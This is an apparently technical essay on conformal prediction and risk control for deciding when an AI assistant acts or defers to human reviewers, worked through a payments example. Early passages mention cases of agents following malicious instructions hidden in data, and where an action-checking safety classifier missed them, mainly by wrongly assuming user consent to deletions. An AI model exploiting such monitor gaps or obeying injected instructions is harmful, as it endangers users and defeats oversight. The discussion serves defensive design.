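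Synthetic examples are easier to collect. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to leak data. This estimate is much more precise, but it applies to a different population of actions. In the later tests with Apollo Research, the miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. Anthropic warns that the 7% figure "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic".

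### Searching for regions with many errors

A program can search cases with known answers for subsets in which the model errs unusually often, so nobody has to define danger in advance. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods for prediction sets. AFCP chooses a sensitive attribute, such as sex or education, for each new case and calibrates on people who share it. It can also choose no attribute. FaReG searches a learned representation of the data, so it can find groups that no single attribute describes.

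Searching for high-error subsets requires enough labelled cases in each subset to distinguish a real problem from chance. If a program checks 1,000 separate subsets of 20 cases, each with a true error rate of 2%, about seven will show error rates of 15% or more by chance. The designer must then use fresh data to calibrate any subset the program finds.

The more serious limitation is that errors can be most frequent on one kind of input and most costly on another. Suppose the assistant gets 1% of large payments wrong, at an average cost of £50,000 per error, and 10% of meeting summaries in French wrong, at an average cost of £5 per error. The expected loss is £500 per payment and 50p per summary. A search for high error rates would flag the French summaries but not the payments, whose error rate is below the 2% target. The calibration set also has so few large payments that it would probably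 contain no payment errors.

Methods that learn a partition have the same limitation. Zhong, Tai and colleagues propose one in which each case can belong partly to several groups. It works as follows:

1. Train a model that gives each case a set of weights over a small number of learned patterns.
2. For each pattern, estimate how the conformal scores are distributed.
3. For a new case, blend these distributions according to its weights, and convert each possible answer's score into a percentile of the blend.
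4. Apply ordinary split conformal prediction to the percentiles, using separate calibration data.

In the blood-pressure example, an error of 7 mmHg might be at the 98th percentile for a patient with stable readings but only at the 80th for one whose readings vary widely. A single percentile threshold would then give the second patient a wider interval.

The method keeps the marginal guarantee because a percentile is itself a score. If the estimated distributions were exactly right, coverage would also reach the target in every group, including groups nobody had named. In practice the estimates are imperfect, and they are least reliable for cases unlike most of the training data. Zhong, Tai and colleagues report that, compared with existing methods, the method has smaller coverage gaps between subgroups on synthetic and real data, with prediction sets of similar or smaller size.

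In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) group cases by the classifier's confidence and a trust score to look for confident mistakes. The trust score is the distance to the nearest training example of any other class, divided by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class. High confidence with a low trust score suggests a mistake. This grouping improved coverage across skin types in photographs of skin conditions, although the method had no information about skin type. But the method treats a confident mistake about a harmless rash the same as one about a melanoma.

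*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (CVPR 2026) adapts thresholds to individual prompts. A language model generates several answers, a second model scores them, and the system keeps those that pass a threshold, aiming to keep at least one correct answer. The system sets the threshold with the quantile-regression method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, using features that indicate how difficult the prompt is. Harder prompts get a looser threshold, so the system keeps more answers.

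On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the measure of difficulty was the average score of five sampled answers. With a 90% target, a single threshold achieved 56% coverage in the worst group of prompts and kept an average of 4.4 answers, while the adaptive threshold achieved 86% and kept 1.5. However, keeping only the top-ranked answer gave 87% coverage in the worst group and 96% overall, so the adaptive threshold improved on the single threshold but not on this simpler method.

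On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the coverage target was 80%. One version of the method raised coverage in the worst group from 65% to 76%. A version that kept fewer answers left it at 65%, and its overall coverage fell to 76%, below the target. In both experiments, the difficulty measures reflect how likely the model is to be wrong and don't account for the harm an error would cause, such as a wrong dose of medicine for a child.

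### Are stakes easier to recognise than errors?

A defender of detectors could reply that stakes are often easier to recognise than errors. The assistant can tell that a payment is large from the amount alone, but to tell that it is wrong, it has to know whether the organisation owes the money and to whom. A detector could therefore flag a large payment even when the assistant is confidently wrong about it, a case in which the assistant's own risk score doesn't help.

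Anthropic's results partly support this. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes without agreeing to overwrite the project's history. A detector that ignored consent would have stopped these actions, but also every deletion the user wanted.

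Gao's results are more mixed. With a 5% false-alarm limit, the combined monitor caught 64% of high-stakes inputs. A similar monitor caught only one of 38 cases in which an agent later followed malicious instructions hidden in its data. But another caught 72% of the requests that a language model would later refuse, so predicting what a model will do isn't always harder than recognising high-stakes inputs. Gao did not design the tests for this comparison, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

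The reply is weakest when the stakes depend on facts outside the input. A forged invoice may look exactly like a real one, and whether it is safe to share a file depends on what the file contains and who can open it. In the study by McKenzie and colleagues, human raters agreed 78% of the time, which suggests that people often disagree about what counts as high-stakes.

Designers can avoid some of these problems by checking the proposed action instead of the request. The request "Sort out yesterday's invoice" doesn't include an amount, but a check can read the amount from the payment the assistant prepares. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge a command by its real effects rather than its wording. Checking the action works best for payments, deletions and other actions whose consequences software can inspect. It works less well for advice, because a dangerous error in a medical answer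 may be a single wrong number in an otherwise ordinary paragraph.

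## What if the dangerous group has almost no calibration data?

A separate threshold is useless if the group has too few calibration examples, as with the ten or so large payments in a random calibration set of 999 requests.

The minimum size follows from the formula for the threshold. Split conformal prediction uses the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest score, where n is now the number of calibration examples in the group. A score with that rank exists only if (1−α)(n+1) ≤ n, which rearranges to

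n ≥ 1/α − 1.

With fewer than 1/α − 1 calibration examples, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer. The act-or-ask rule has the same minimum, because even with no calibration errors it requires 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

A new case can be worse than anything in the calibration data. Given ten past payments, the next one has a one-in-eleven chance of being the worst of the eleven, so even a threshold set at the highest of the ten scores would miss 9.1% of the time on average.

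A 2% bound needs 49 large payments and a 0.1% bound needs 999. Since large payments are 1% of requests, the designer would have to label about 4,900 random requests to find 49 on average, or about 6,100 to be 95% sure of finding that many. For the 0.1% bound, the designer would have to label about 100,000, which is as many requests as the assistant will serve.

When a group has exactly the minimum number of calibration payments, the rule allows no errors among them, so the assistant can act only on payments whose estimated risk is lower than that of every calibration payment it would get wrong. With a 2% target, the rule allows one error among 99 calibration payments and two among 149.

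### A bound for the calibration set in hand

These minimums are for a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets. The designer has only one set, and in a small group the error rate depends heavily on which examples happen to be drawn.

Across calibration sets, coverage follows the Beta distribution introduced earlier if the examples are independent and no scores tie. For each calibration score, the share of all cases in the group that score at or below it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Coverage is this share at the threshold, so it is the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers, with k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, and has a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n+1), and its variance is about α(1−α)/(n+2).

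*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of the distribution of coverage across calibration sets, and that the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage. With 49 calibration examples and a 2% error target, the long-run error rate averages 2% across calibration sets, but about 37% of them give a higher rate. Ding and colleagues give the example of a class with ten calibration examples and a 90% coverage target, where coverage falls below 80% for about 10.7% of calibration sets.

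The assistant's long-run rate of wrong unassisted actions follows the same distribution, except that the rate can't exceed the share of payments the assistant would get wrong if it never deferred.

To guarantee a rate of at most p with confidence 1−δ, the designer chooses in advance how many calibration errors to allow. If the true rate were p, the number of errors among n independent examples would follow a binomial distribution. The designer may allow m errors if

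Σ (from i = 0 to m) of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of n. In words, a system with an error rate of p would have to be lucky to make so few errors, with a probability of at most δ. This is the exact binomial bound. It also follows from the Beta distribution, which Hulsman connects to Wilks's classical work on tolerance intervals.

With no errors allowed, the condition becomes (1−p)ⁿ ≤ δ. For 95% confidence, n must be about 3/p. A designer therefore needs 149 error-free trials to show that the error rate is at most 2%, 2,995 to show that it is at most 0.1%, and about three billion to show that it is at most one in a billion.

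The table gives the smallest bounds that a group of each size can support.

| Large payments in the calibration set | Random requests needed to find them | Smallest average bound | Smallest bound with 95% confidence, no errors | Same, one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.1% | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 49 | 4,900 | 2.0% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| 149 | 14,900 | 0.67% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 999 | 99,900 | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.47% |
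| 2,995 | 299,500 | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.16% |

General-purpose formulas are much too loose for small groups. With 49 examples and a target error rate α of 2%, the exact calculation limits the long-run error rate to 5.9% with 95% confidence. An exponential bound from Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a limit of 19.5%, and a bound from Duchi that takes account of α gives 19.7%. With 999 examples, the exact limit is 2.8%, and Duchi's bound comes closer to it (3.6%) than the exponential bound does (5.9%).

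All the confidence figures assume that the examples are independent. If 2,000 of the 2,995 payments were monthly transfers to the same few suppliers, the sample would provide much less evidence about payments in general than 2,995 independent payments would.

### Borrowing data from other groups

A designer with only ten large payments in the calibration data could still apply the pooled threshold to large payments, but the bound for them would be vacuous because they make up less than 2% of requests. The designer could instead have the assistant defer on every large payment (blanket deferral) or borrow calibration data from other groups, though each way of borrowing gives up part of the guarantee.

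The simplest option is to merge the group with a larger one. Ten payments above £10,000 and 40 between £1,000 and £10,000 make a cell of 50, which is just enough for a 2% bound. But the bound applies only to the merged cell as a whole. All the cell's errors could fall on the payments above £10,000, and if those make up a fifth of the cell, their error rate could be 10%.

Rafe and Das make this trade explicit in their study of Texas crashes. Their rule merges a sparse cell into a broader parent, using counts from the training data so that the partition is fixed before calibration. The minimum cell size is 50 × ⌈2/α⌉, which is 1,000 records for a 90% target and would be 5,000 for a 98% target. They chose this minimum to keep the threshold and later audits precise, but the guarantee itself doesn't require it. No Texas cell was small enough to be merged.

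Merging by subject matter can combine groups that behave very differently. Ding and colleagues instead cluster classes with similar scores:

1. Split the calibration data at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, summarise each class by several quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90th percentile.
3. Group classes with similar summaries, using a standard clustering algorithm.
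4. In the second part, compute one threshold for each cluster.

Coverage then meets the target in each cluster, but in each class only if all the classes in a cluster have the same score distribution. If the largest gap between the classes' cumulative score curves is at most ε, coverage in each class is at least 1 − α − ε. With α = 2% and ε = 5%, guaranteed coverage is 93%, so the permitted error rate rises from 2% to 7%.

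A small group also can't provide good evidence about ε. With 49 examples, the observed cumulative curve can be about 19 percentage points away from the true one at 95% confidence. If a class has too few examples to compute the highest quantile, the method doesn't cluster it and gives it the pooled threshold instead. For a 2% target, this applies to any class with fewer than 49 examples in the first part of the data. A class of ten large payments would therefore get the pooled threshold, with no error guarantee of its own.

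Shrinkage avoids this sharp cut-off by blending the group's threshold with the pooled one. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (Rafe and Das, 2026) gives the group's own threshold the weight n/(n + 50), where n is the number of calibration examples in the group, so a group with 50 examples gets the midpoint between the two. The blend is meant to balance two errors, since the group's own threshold is noisy and the pooled one is stable but may be wrong for the group. It has no coverage guarantee, because the proof relies on the threshold having a known rank among the group's scores.

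The constant 50 amounts to an assumption about how much groups differ. Under the formula Rafe and Das derive, a group whose correct threshold is far from the pooled one should get much less shrinkage. But the designer can hardly tell from ten examples whether a group's threshold is that far away. If the group is below the minimum size and the scores have no upper limit, its own threshold for prediction sets is infinite, and so is any blend that gives that threshold weight.

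Bayesian pooling makes a similar assumption through a prior distribution. Suppose the assistant has made errors on about 1% of other kinds of request, and the designer treats this as equivalent to 100 past large payments with one error (a Beta(1, 99) prior). Before seeing any large payments, the designer would be 95% sure that the error rate on them is below 3.0%. After ten large payments without an error, the limit falls to 2.7%. Those ten payments alone would support a limit of only 25.9%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the assumption that large payments resemble other requests.

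### Copies, synthetic examples and reweighting

Copying each of the ten payments five times produces 50 records, which satisfies the formula but adds no information. The next payment still has a one-in-eleven chance of being worse than all ten. Oversampling helps only if it means collecting more real payments.

Synthetic payments are easy to generate, but calibrating on them gives a guarantee only for synthetic payments. Results on real cases can be considerably worse, as they were for Anthropic's classifier. The designer can train on synthetic payments and keep the real ones for calibration, because the guarantee holds however the model was trained.

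A designer can also reweight examples from another source to resemble the target group. In weighted conformal prediction, each calibration example is weighted by how many times as common its features are in the target group as in the source. The threshold is the smallest score such that the calibration examples at or below it hold at least 1−α of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight. If the new case holds more than α of the total, the threshold is infinite.

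The minimum therefore applies to total weight as well. For a 2% bound, the calibration weights must add up to at least 49 times the weight of the new case. If smaller payments average a tenth of the new case's weight, the designer needs about 490 of them.

Reweighting works only if features relate to outcomes in the same way in both groups, and if every kind of input in the target group could also occur in the source group. The second condition fails when the features include the field that defines the target group. If that group is payments above £10,000 and the amount is a feature, no smaller payment has the same features as a larger one, so the correct weight for every smaller payment is zero. To use the smaller payments, the designer has to leave out the amount and assume that it makes no difference to the outcome once the supplier and the wording are known. That assumption is false if,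 as in the earlier example, only the larger payment needs a director's approval.

In the Texas paper, Rafe and Das show that with imperfect weights, coverage is at least 1−α minus the total variation distance between the target inputs and the reweighted source. They also note that no method can put an upper limit on this distance from unlabelled samples without further assumptions. The designer therefore knows that coverage may fall below 1−α, but not by how much.

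### How thin groups perform in practice

In their survey study, Rafe and Das examined groups that were above the minimum size but still small. They used data from 4,591 respondents to an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey to forecast answers, on a five-point scale, to a question about the effect people expect AI to have. They divided the respondents into 12 groups by race and education, with 32 to 355 calibration examples each, and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits with a 90% target.

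For the best model, separate thresholds widened the average gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups from 13.5 to 14.7 percentage points and made the prediction sets slightly larger. Shrinkage gave a gap of 13.3 points, about the same as the pooled threshold. When the researchers also used survey weights to set the separate thresholds, the gap grew to 17.7 points.

Rafe and Das conclude that separate thresholds are not a dependable remedy when groups are this small. Coverage is indeed unstable, but the gap between groups overstates the failure. Averaged over the 100 splits, coverage in the worst-covered group rose from 86.7% with the pooled threshold to 89.7% with separate ones. This matches the guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets. The gap instead compares the groups with the highest and lowest coverage within each split, which differ partly by chance.

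The test groups were small too. Even if every group's true coverage were 90%, chance would produce an average gap of roughly 12 points in test groups of this size. Much of the measured gap is therefore probably noise, and separate thresholds add more. With separate thresholds, coverage for college-educated Black respondents, who had about 45 calibration examples, rose from 86.7% to 92.5%, and their prediction sets grew by 0.44 answers on average, while the largest group barely changed.

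Group size probably explains why separate thresholds worked in the Texas study, which had thousands of calibration records per group, but did worse than the pooled band in the Alzheimer's forecasts, which had about 17 visits per group.

Ding and colleagues varied the amount of calibration data. The table shows their results on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a 90% coverage target, using one common score. The coverage gap is the average number of percentage points by which a class's coverage is above or below the target.

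| Average examples per class | Pooled threshold: gap / labels per set | Separate thresholds: gap / labels per set | Clustered thresholds: gap / labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 7.7 / 354.4 | 4.9 / 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 5.4 / 23.0 | 3.9 / 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3 / 1.9 | 3.4 / 5.1 | 3.1 / 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 2.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.7 |

The sets of 354 labels result from the requirement that each class have at least nine examples for a 90% target. When classes have ten examples on average, random sampling leaves about a third of them with fewer than nine, and those labels then appear in every set. Part of the 7.7-point gap is therefore excess coverage, which is useless but not dangerous.

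Clustering did well in these tests because many classes had similar scores. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose classes vary widely in size, with 75 examples per class, separate thresholds still produced sets averaging 55 labels, while clustering produced sets averaging fewer than four. Ding and colleagues recommend separate thresholds once the rarest class has at least about 100 examples. That advice is for a 90% target, and a 98% target would presumably require several times as many.

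### When to defer on the whole group

Deferring every case in the group to reviewers requires no calibration data from the group and no assumptions about other groups. It is a good choice if the group is small, reviewers are available, and they make fewer serious mistakes on these cases than the system would.

In the running example, deferring on all large payments means reviewing 1,000 requests, or 1% of the total. At five minutes each and £40 an hour, the reviews take about 83 hours and cost about £3,300. If a wrong payment costs £50,000 on average, a £3.33 review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an error by more than one in 15,000. For a routine request where a mistake costs £5, the review would have to lower that chance by 67 percentage points.

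The saving depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose the assistant would get 2% of large payments wrong if it acted on all of them, which is 20 payments at a cost of £1 million. Reviewers with an error rate of 0.5% would get five wrong, at a cost of £250,000. Reviewers with an error rate of 3% would get 30 wrong, more than the assistant, but the loss recorded under the act-or-ask rule would still be zero.

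Human reviewers may not do better, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved many dangerous commands. The binomial bound also applies to people, so it takes 149 checked reviews without an error to show with 95% confidence that reviewers get at most 2% of payments wrong.

The review workload grows quickly if the group is hard to identify. Reviewing all 5,900 requests flagged by the detector in the previous section would take about 490 hours. Deferring on ten groups with little calibration data, each making up 1% of requests, would send up to a tenth of all requests to a human. Deferral may also do harm if a decision can't wait until a reviewer is free.

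Blanket deferral can also be temporary. While human reviewers decide on every large payment, the assistant can record what it would have done, and each decision supplies a calibration example. Over 100,000 requests, this would yield about 1,000 large payments, just enough for an average bound of 0.1%. Showing the same rate with 95% confidence would require 2,995 payments without an error, which would take about three times as long. The designer should fix the number of payments in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result would invalidate the bound. The reviewers' own error rate must also be below the target. If they are wrong on 0.5% of payments, agreement with them can't establish an error rate of 0.1%.

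## Does weighting errors by severity solve the problem?

The guarantees so far count every wrong action as one error, whether it wastes five minutes or sends £50,000 to the wrong supplier. A designer can instead limit the average severity-weighted loss per request, where each error counts in proportion to the harm it does. In the running example, this can cut the permitted number of wrong large payments from 1,000 to five. However, the method requires a large calibration set, and the designer must know in advance how much harm a single error can do.

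### Conformal risk control

The act-or-ask rule is a special case of conformal risk control, with a loss of either 0 or 1 on each request. In the general method, the loss can be any number from 0 to a known maximum, B. The loss must never rise as the system becomes more cautious, and at the most cautious setting it must be at most the target α on every request. Deferral has a loss of 0 in the running example, so deferring on everything meets the second condition.

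The designer chooses the least cautious setting, here the largest deference threshold λ on a finite list, for which

(n/(n+1)) × (average calibration loss) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The target α now limits the expected loss per request. The left-hand side is the total calibration loss plus B, divided by n + 1. B replaces the 1 that the act-or-ask rule adds for the new request.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss on a new request is then at most α. The proof is the same as for the act-or-ask rule, with losses in place of error counts. The new request's loss is at most B, so any threshold that satisfies the rule keeps the average loss over all n + 1 requests at or below α. Let λ* be the largest threshold that keeps this average at or below α. The chosen threshold is never higher than λ*. By exchangeability, the expected loss at λ* is at most α. A lower threshold is more cautious,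 and more caution never raises the loss, so the expected loss at the chosen threshold is also at most α.

Losses can also vary with the size of the error. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested software that outlines polyps in images of the gut, and used the share of polyp pixels outside the outline as the loss. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

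*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) applies a graded loss to a language model that either acts or defers to a "guardian", which can be a more cautious model or a human expert. The language model shortlists actions, and the loss is the gap between the guardian's rating of the best action available and its rating of the best one on the shortlist. A harm that the guardian doesn't recognise therefore adds nothing to the loss.

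### Severity weights in the running example

Suppose an ordinary error has a loss of 1, a high-stakes error has a loss of 1,000, and the designers want an expected loss of at most 0.05 per request. Even if the assistant makes no errors on the calibration set, the rule requires 1,000/(n+1) ≤ 0.05, so the designers need at least 19,999 calibration examples. With exactly that many, a single ordinary error would violate the rule. With 99,999 examples, the rule allows a total calibration loss of 4,000, which could be four high-stakes errors or 4,000 ordinary ones.

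Over 100,000 requests, the guarantee limits the expected total loss to 5,000. Five wrong payments among the 1,000 large ones, an error rate of 0.5%, would reach that limit. In general, if the region's share of inputs is π and each error there has severity s, the error rate in the region is at most α/(πs), which is the earlier α/π limit divided by the severity.

Designers don't have to define the high-stakes region beforehand. Reviewers weight each calibration error by its severity once they know what went wrong, so an error on a dangerous request gets its full weight even if the request looked routine. The assistant doesn't have to identify such requests when they arrive.

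If software can recognise large payments, though, a separate threshold for them gives the same protection with far less labelling. A 0.5% error limit on large payments requires 199 large payments for calibration, which the designers can take from past records. The weighted rule requires 19,999 random requests, of which about 200 would be large payments.

Weighting the loss also doesn't determine which requests the assistant should defer. If its risk score reflects only the chance of an error, the rule can reduce wrong payments only by lowering the threshold for routine requests too. A better score would multiply the chance of an error by its severity. With a threshold of 0.2, the assistant would act on a routine request if the estimated chance of an error was at most 20%, and on a large payment only if it was at most 0.02%. The guarantee holds for either score, but the second is useful only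 if the assistant can recognise large payments and estimate very small risks.

### How the maximum loss limits the guarantee

The rule adds B/(n+1) regardless of the calibration data, so the assistant can act only if α is at least that large. The guarantee permits an expected Nα/B worst-case errors over N requests, which is therefore at least N/(n+1). With 999 calibration examples, that minimum is 100 worst-case errors, on average, in 100,000 requests. Changing the weights doesn't change the minimum. Reducing it to one error would require 99,999 examples.

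The designers also have to set B at least as high as the largest possible loss. They can't rely on the largest loss in the calibration set, because a later one could be larger. If they set B to 1,000 but a wrong payment can cost 5,000, the five permitted errors could cost 25,000, five times the intended limit. Sometimes they can enforce a maximum, for example by having the bank refuse any payment above a fixed amount, but a leaked password or a deleted customer database has no obvious maximum cost.

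The maximum loss can be smaller if the setting itself limits the harm. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) starts from a variant that replaces B with the largest loss possible at each setting. Suppose the designers calibrate a cap on the size of payments instead of a risk threshold. If a £50,000 error has a loss of 1,000, then the worst loss at a cap of £1,000 is 20, and 399 examples are enough for a target of 0.05. A risk threshold doesn't limit the loss in this way, because the assistant may confidently misjudge a payment of any size.

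### Trading small harms against large ones

The guarantee limits only the weighted total, so five wrong large payments are as acceptable as 5,000 ordinary errors. Better performance on routine requests can therefore allow more catastrophes. Suppose that, with 99,999 calibration examples, the chosen threshold gives 3,000 ordinary errors and one wrong large payment. If a new model makes half as many ordinary errors, the rule could raise the threshold on fresh calibration data until there were two wrong large payments, because the new total of 1,500 + 2,000 would still be below the earlier total of 4,000.

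The polyp example has the same weakness. Missing a tenth of each polyp gives the same average loss as missing one polyp in ten entirely, but a doctor would probably still find the polyps in the first case.

The weights determine how much small harm counts as equal to one large harm. They are value judgements and cannot be derived from a calibration set. The table shows what the weights imply for a target of 0.05 and 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are high-stakes.

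| Cost of a high-stakes error (ordinary error = 1) | Fewest calibration examples | High-stakes errors allowed | Highest error rate in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 100 | 1,999 | 50 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 19,999 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 199,999 | 0.5 | 0.05% |

A firm that loses £50,000 on a wrong payment and £5 on an ordinary mistake should weight the wrong payment 10,000 times as heavily. If the wrong payment also causes a supplier to miss its payroll, the firm may leave that harm out of the weight because somebody else bears it. The guarantee would then cover only the losses the firm chose to count.

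### Losses with no maximum

If a loss has no known maximum, the designer can't compute B/(n+1), and no other assumption-free method can give a useful upper limit on the expected loss. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that data can't provide a useful upper limit on a mean without some restriction on the distribution.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) shows that an event with probability τ and loss v/τ adds v to the expected loss, however small τ is. Suppose the assistant incurs no loss on 999 calibration requests. A one-in-a-million event would be missing from 99.9% of calibration sets of that size. If its loss were 50 million, it would add 50 to the expected loss per request, a thousand times the target of 0.05.

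The full argument resembles the proof that no method can protect every input. Suppose a method produces an upper limit on expected loss that is correct at least 95% of the time under every distribution. Take any distribution and mix in the rare event with probability τ, making its loss large enough that the expected loss is at least v. The method's limit must then be at least v in at least 95% of data sets. But a data set of size n includes the rare event with probability at most nτ, and otherwise looks the same as one from the original distribution. Since τ can be as small as we like, the limit must also be at least v in at least 95% of data sets from the original distribution. This is true for every v, so the limit is infinite at least 95% of the time.

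The same problem affects the assistant's decisions on any input where the loss from a wrong action is unbounded. Suppose a request with that input arrives with probability τ and acting on it causes a loss of v/τ. To keep the expected loss at or below α, the assistant can act on that input with probability at most α/v. When τ is small, the calibration data will almost never include such a request, and v can be arbitrarily large, so a distribution-free guarantee would require the assistant to defer on every such input.

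The designer can avoid the theorem only by assuming something about large losses. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) assumes that all values lie in a known finite interval. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) gives the alternatives as a known limit on the variance or a condition on how quickly large values become rare. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) assumes a limit on the average squared loss instead of a maximum loss, and its error bounds shrink with more data at the same rate as those for bounded losses.

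Calibration data can't confirm these assumptions. The one-in-a-million event that costs 50 million would add 2.5 billion to the average squared loss but would be missing from 99.9% of calibration sets. If the designer assumes only that losses can't be negative, data can show that the expected loss is high but never that it is low.

A designer could also cap the recorded loss at 1,000. The guarantee would then hold for the capped loss, in which an error with an actual loss of a billion counts the same as one with a loss of 1,000.

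### Severity and deaths in the Texas crash records

Rafe and Das weighted errors by severity in their prediction sets for injuries in Texas crashes. The loss was zero if a driver's set contained the recorded injury. Otherwise, it was the cost of that injury on a US government scale, divided by the cost of a death, so it ranged from 0 to 1.

The targets first planned, between 0.01 and 0.10, were far too loose because they would have allowed every set to omit the recorded injury. Few of the drivers were seriously hurt, so even then the average loss would be only about 0.005, with deaths accounting for about 0.003 of it.

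They also derived a bound for the driver's true injury, which the police may misjudge. It allows for the true injury being too far from the recorded one in 2% of drivers, and counts each of these drivers as an omitted death. This adds 0.02 to the bound, which is four times the loss from omitting every injury, so the bound is vacuous at every target, even zero.

A second bound counts an omitted death as 1 and everything else as 0, so getting minor injuries right can't offset omitting a death. It needs no 2% allowance, but it holds only if the records list every death as a death. They won't if a driver dies after the officer files the report and nobody amends it.

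This bound limits the share of all drivers who both died and had a set that omitted death. The share of deaths that the sets omit can be as high as the target divided by the share of drivers who died, which is the α/π limit again. In the test data, 2,475 of 810,082 drivers died, or 0.31%. All the planned targets were above this share, so the rule selected the smallest sets, which omitted 1,544 of the deaths (62.4%). The bound still held because those deaths were 0.19% of all drivers.

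With a target of 0.05%, the sets omitted 16.2% of deaths, close to the 16.4% that the bound allows. Limiting omissions to 2% of deaths would require a target of about 0.006% and roughly 16,400 calibration records. The Texas study had 808,594, but few designers have that many. Rafe and Das advise agencies to choose a target well below the share of drivers who die and to report both the bound and the share of deaths omitted.

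Ordinary 90% prediction sets were also a poor screen for severe injuries. Rafe and Das tested a rule that sent a record for review whenever its set included a serious injury or death. With sets from the ordered logit, the rule flagged 2.0% of records and missed 65.3% of serious injuries and deaths. With the much wider sets from gradient boosting, it missed 14.3% but flagged 41.2% of records.

### When more caution can raise the loss

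The act-or-ask rule counts every deferral as harmless. A complete severity-weighted loss would include the reviewers' mistakes, but then the loss could rise as the assistant defers more, since a reviewer may reject a payment that the assistant would have handled correctly. If reviewers get 0.5% of the 1,000 large payments wrong, deferring on all of them adds 5,000 to the total loss, or 0.05 per request, which reaches the target even if there are no routine mistakes.

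Conformal risk control can fail for such losses. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives a counterexample with two calibration examples and four settings. The most cautious setting is safe, and no loss is more than 1.5 times the target, yet the expected loss exceeds the target.

Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a simple repair, which is to replace each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The adjusted loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, so the original proof applies. But the repair still requires the most cautious setting to be safe on every request, and that condition fails if a reviewer gets even one large payment wrong.

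Two papers from 2026 drop the requirement that caution never raises the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) relies instead on stability, comparing the threshold chosen with all n + 1 examples to the one chosen with one example left out. If leaving out each example in turn raises the loss on that example by at most some amount on average, the expected loss on a new request exceeds the target by at most that amount. The amount is zero for ordinary conformal risk control. For a general bounded loss, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, provided that a safe setting exists and the examples are independent.

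This theorem also covers the error rate per action, which can rise as the system becomes more cautious. The expected share of requests with a wrong action is at most α times the share on which the system acts, plus a correction that is small if removing one calibration example hardly moves the threshold. The error rate per action is therefore at most α plus the correction divided by the share of requests acted on, so the correction matters most for a system that rarely acts. The corollary in the paper doesn't divide the correction by this share.

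Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, need only the average loss at the most cautious setting to meet the target, so they can allow for occasional costly mistakes by reviewers. If the designer chooses among m settings using n independent examples, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most

B × √(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

The designer can subtract this excess from the target beforehand. With losses of at most 1, 100 settings and 10,000 examples, the excess is 0.018. Raising the maximum loss to 1,000 increases it to 17.8, which is 356 times the target of 0.05. The designer would then need about 1.3 billion examples to bring it below 0.05, compared with the 19,999 needed when deferral is harmless. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the excess can't shrink at a faster rate for this rule in general, but they also give versions that do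 better when losses vary little.

These results allow the loss to rise as the system becomes more cautious, but they still require a known maximum loss. When that maximum is large, they need much more calibration data than methods that assume the loss never rises with caution.

### Tighter and longer-lasting bounds

Ordinary conformal risk control often leaves part of the permitted loss unused, especially with little data. Bai and Ramdas calculate the unused amount for every possible set of n + 1 examples. They redistribute it among the examples, treating each in turn as the unseen one, and then choose a less cautious setting. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with 50 calibration examples and a target loss of 15%. Repeating the procedure raised the average loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and cut the average prediction set from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

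That helps someone who wants small prediction sets, but it would make the assistant defer less often and cause more harm, closer to the permitted maximum. The method still assumes that the loss has a known maximum and never rises with caution, and it doesn't change how the harm is divided between large payments and routine requests.

*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) replaces a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets with one that holds for the particular set the designer has. Its method keeps the expected loss below the target with a stated confidence, even as the designer adds more data.

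Designers who defer on every large payment while collecting examples could recalibrate as often as they liked, provided the examples were independent. With a maximum loss of 1,000, a target of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the method's formula requires about 145,000 random requests before the assistant can act at all.

### When expected harm is the right quantity

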